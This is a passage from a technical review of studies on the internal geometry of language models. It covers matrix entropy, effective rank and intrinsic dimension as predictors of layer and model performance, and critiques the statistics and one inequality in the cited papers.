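On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. The larger gains are better evidence for an advantage in intermediate layers than the number of tasks is, because if the layers of a 24-layer model differed only by chance, one of the first 23 would still be the best on about 96 per cent of tasks.

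To explain these gains, Skean and colleagues measured the geometry of each layer in several ways. Their central measure is matrix entropy. Let the rows of a matrix Z be the vectors in a cloud, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which measure how far the cloud extends in each of its main directions. Divide each eigenvalue by their total to get its share pᵢ. The entropy of order α is

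S_α = log( Σ pᵢ^α ) / (1 − α),

which approaches S₁ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ as α approaches 1. If the cloud extends equally in r directions, S₁ is log r, so exp(S₁) counts the directions. If one direction dominates, exp(S₁) is close to 1. Prompt entropy applies this formula to the tokens of one text, and dataset entropy applies it to the average vectors of many texts.

Skean and colleagues also measured curvature and invariance to typing errors. For the latter, they made two damaged copies of each text by splitting words and changing characters, and used three scores to test whether the copies stayed close together:

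- **InfoNCE** is a loss that is low when each copy is easy to match with its partner.
- **LiDAR** compares the spread between different texts with the spread between copies of the same text.
- **DiME** uses matrix entropy to compare the true pairs of copies with random pairs.

They report strong associations between these measures and task performance in Pythia 410M and BERT. For the main comparison they used distance correlation, which is 0 for independent quantities and close to 1 for strongly dependent ones, but doesn't show whether the relationship is positive or negative. The best predictor differed between the two models. In Pythia, DiME had the strongest association, and curvature and InfoNCE were also strong. In BERT, LiDAR and dataset entropy had the strongest associations.

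In Pythia, all the rank correlations with performance were negative except the one for InfoNCE. Better performance therefore went with lower entropy and straighter paths. It also went with lower LiDAR and DiME scores and a higher InfoNCE loss, all of which indicate less invariance to typing errors. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's framework, in which invariance is a sign of good representations.

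It is also unclear whether these correlations compare layers or tasks. The text presents them as layer-wise results, but the captions describe task performance "averaged across layers". The signs of the correlations fit a comparison of layers, since Pythia's middle layers have the lowest entropy and LiDAR scores and tend to perform best. If the correlations do compare layers, any quantity that peaks or dips in the middle would correlate with performance, including a layer's distance from the middle of the network. Skean and colleagues do not test their measures against such a simple predictor.

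They also do not break the correlations down by type of task, so a strong link for classification could hide a weak one for clustering. Their tasks overlap only partly with those in the studies of ID. The tasks include tweet sentiment, toxic comments, newsgroup topics and duplicate questions, but not grammatical acceptability or exam questions.

### The inequality between effective rank and entropy

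Skean and colleagues claim that effective rank sets a lower limit on entropy. Effective rank has almost the same formula, but it uses the singular values σᵢ of Z, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues:

qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ, effective rank = exp( −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ ).

Effective rank is at least exp(S₁), whereas their theorem states that it is at most exp(S₁). For example, singular values of 2 and 1 have shares of 2/3 and 1/3, which give an effective rank of 1.89. The corresponding eigenvalues are 4 and 1, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so exp(S₁) is 1.65.

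The error is that the proof normalises the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to 1, but still treats each eigenvalue as the square of its singular value. Both can be true only if the cloud extends in a single direction. Squaring the values before normalising them increases the largest shares and reduces the smallest, so the eigenvalues are always distributed at least as unevenly as the singular values. The correct inequality is therefore exp(S₁) ≤ effective rank.

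A large effective rank therefore does not guarantee high entropy, contrary to the paper's claim, although the converse is true. This does not affect the measured correlations, which do not depend on the theorem.

Neither quantity can stand in for ID. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have an ID of 1 but an effective rank of 2. So evidence that entropy tracks performance across layers doesn't show that ID does too.

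### Final-layer dimension and accuracy across models

Joshi and colleagues tested whether the ID of the last layer's MLP output predicts which model is most accurate on a task. They correlated ID with accuracy across six Llama models on each of nine datasets, then repeated this for "all the models which perform better than the baseline", without stating how many there were. Neither analysis includes CoLA.

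The table shows Spearman correlations for the Llama models and Pearson correlations for the wider selection. Spearman correlations use only the order of the models, while Pearson correlations use the actual values. The third column and the numbers of models are not in the paper but follow from its results for individual models.

| Dataset | Six Llama models (Spearman) | Without Llama 3 8B Instruct (Spearman) | Models above baseline (Pearson) | Number of models above baseline |
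|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.943 | −0.90 | −0.66 | 6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | −0.771 | −0.60 | −0.81 | 4 |
| AG News | −0.771 | −0.60 | −0.28 | 8 |
| COPA | −0.543 | −0.20 | −0.02 | 7 |
| COLD | −0.486 | – | −0.75 | probably 6 |
| MMLU other | −0.406 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 8 |
| MMLU STEM | −0.371 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7 |
| MMLU humanities | −0.257 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 8 |
| MMLU social sciences | −0.143 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 8 |

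In the Llama family, a lower ID goes with higher accuracy on every dataset, but the strength of the correlation varies widely. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Only the correlation on SST-2 does, with a p-value of 0.017, and even that is weak evidence after nine tests. A standard correction for nine tests lowers the p-value threshold to 0.0056, which only a perfect reverse ordering of the six models would meet. The Pearson correlation on SST-2 is −0.72, weaker than the ±0.81 needed at the 5 per cent level.

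Much of the pattern comes from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has the highest accuracy and the lowest ID of the six on all eight datasets for which the paper gives individual results. Without it, the correlations on sentiment and news topics remain clearly negative, but all four on MMLU become slightly positive. The six models are also not independent cases, because they are three base models and a chat- or instruction-tuned version of each.

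Joshi and colleagues write that the correlation "disappears" when they consider all the models above the baseline, and conclude that final-layer ID is at best a very weak proxy for performance. Their figures support this for COPA and MMLU, but the correlations remain strong on SST-2 (−0.66), Rotten Tomatoes (−0.81) and COLD (−0.75).

Those strong values come from very few models. The paper's average accuracy of 72.07 per cent for Rotten Tomatoes matches the average of just four models: Llama 2 13B, its chat version, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B. Their results also give exactly the printed correlations. On the other datasets with individual results, the averages match selections of six to eight models. With so few points, none of the Pearson correlations is significant at the 5 per cent level.

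These selections also don't follow the stated rule. They leave out models that beat the baseline by less than about a fifth, such as Llama 2 7B with 59.29 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes. They also leave out Phi 2, the most accurate model on both sentiment datasets. Adding Phi 2 weakens the correlation from −0.81 to −0.54 on Rotten Tomatoes and from −0.66 to −0.45 on SST-2.

If we apply the rule literally and include every listed model that scores above 50 per cent, the correlation is −0.57 on both sentiment datasets, with 13 and 12 models, and 0.28 on COPA. Several of the added models score within a percentage point of guessing, so this selection is not obviously better. But the correlation on sentiment is negative however we choose the models, while its sign on COPA depends on which models we include.

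The answer options could explain part of the difference between tasks, and they may also affect the level of the final ID. In the Llama comparison, the link is strongest on SST-2, Rotten Tomatoes and AG News, the datasets with fixed options. COLD does not fit this explanation well, because its options also change but its correlation among the models above the baseline is still −0.75.

### Correct and incorrect answers to individual questions

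Yin and colleagues used intrinsic dimension (ID) to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, comparing examples within each model and dataset. They estimated a local ID for each answer, expected incorrect answers to have higher values, and measured how well ID separated the two groups by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

In Llama 2 7B without solved examples, standard maximum likelihood scored 0.758 on CoQA, 0.754 on TriviaQA, 0.735 on TydiQA-GP and 0.701 on HotpotQA. A version that corrects for uneven density raised the average from 0.737 to 0.746. The best alternative, which measures how much ten sampled answers vary in meaning, averaged 0.694. In Llama 2 13B, the corrected version scored between 0.749 and 0.775.

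The method's performance rose and fell with depth in much the same way as the intrinsic dimension (ID), but one or two layers later. Yin and colleagues therefore used the layer just after the ID peak, which they could find without knowing which answers were correct.

These results are much more uniform across datasets than the correlations between models, but they cover only question answering in one model family. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so they may have counted some true answers as false because the wording differed. They did not test whether local ID would also identify wrong judgements of sentiment or grammar.

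### Choosing a checkpoint or a number of shots

Yin and colleagues also report that ID tends to rise during instruction tuning, and that a higher ID correlates with better generalisation. Janapati and Ji describe this as a way to choose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to keep after training. This is the opposite of the relation for individual answers, where correct answers have a lower ID than incorrect ones. Both can be true, since training may raise the ID of all answers while incorrect answers still have a higher ID than correct ones.

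Janapati and Ji looked for the same pattern in their longer fine-tuning experiment on eight datasets, measuring accuracy and ID on training and validation prompts (examples kept out of training) throughout training. Higher ID generally did not go with higher validation accuracy. Large gains in accuracy sometimes coincided with a drop in ID on both sets of prompts.

For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, the average ID across layers kept rising during fine-tuning after validation accuracy had levelled off. A researcher who chose the checkpoint with the highest ID would get one from late in training, when these models tend to overfit. Comparing IDs between the two sets of prompts would not reliably reveal the overfitting, because they often rose and fell together.

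The type of training may explain why the two findings differ. Instruction tuning covers many kinds of request, whereas Janapati and Ji trained each model on a single small dataset, which it could soon begin to memorise. The original finding was also about question answering, while most of the eight datasets involve classification. In addition, a correlation over successive checkpoints can easily arise by chance, because ID and accuracy will correlate if both rise during a training run, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

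Janapati and Ji are more optimistic about using ID to choose the number of shots. In five of the six model-dataset combinations they tested with up to 20 shots, the number of shots with the highest average ID also gave the highest accuracy or close to it. They suggest that choosing the number this way could help keep prompts short without losing accuracy.

The match is less impressive if accuracy has already levelled off, because many shot counts then give close to the best accuracy. In the separate comparison with four models, going from five to ten shots changed average accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on the three datasets in these experiments, MMLU, CommonsenseQA and QNLI. Always using ten shots might therefore work about as well as measuring the ID.

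The rule of choosing the setting with the higher ID also fails when fine-tuning is an option. Fine-tuned models had a lower ID than models with several shots, but the highest average accuracy on all eight datasets. Following the rule would mean choosing ten shots over fine-tuning, which would lower accuracy by 11 percentage points on SST-2 and by more than 24 on MultiNLI.
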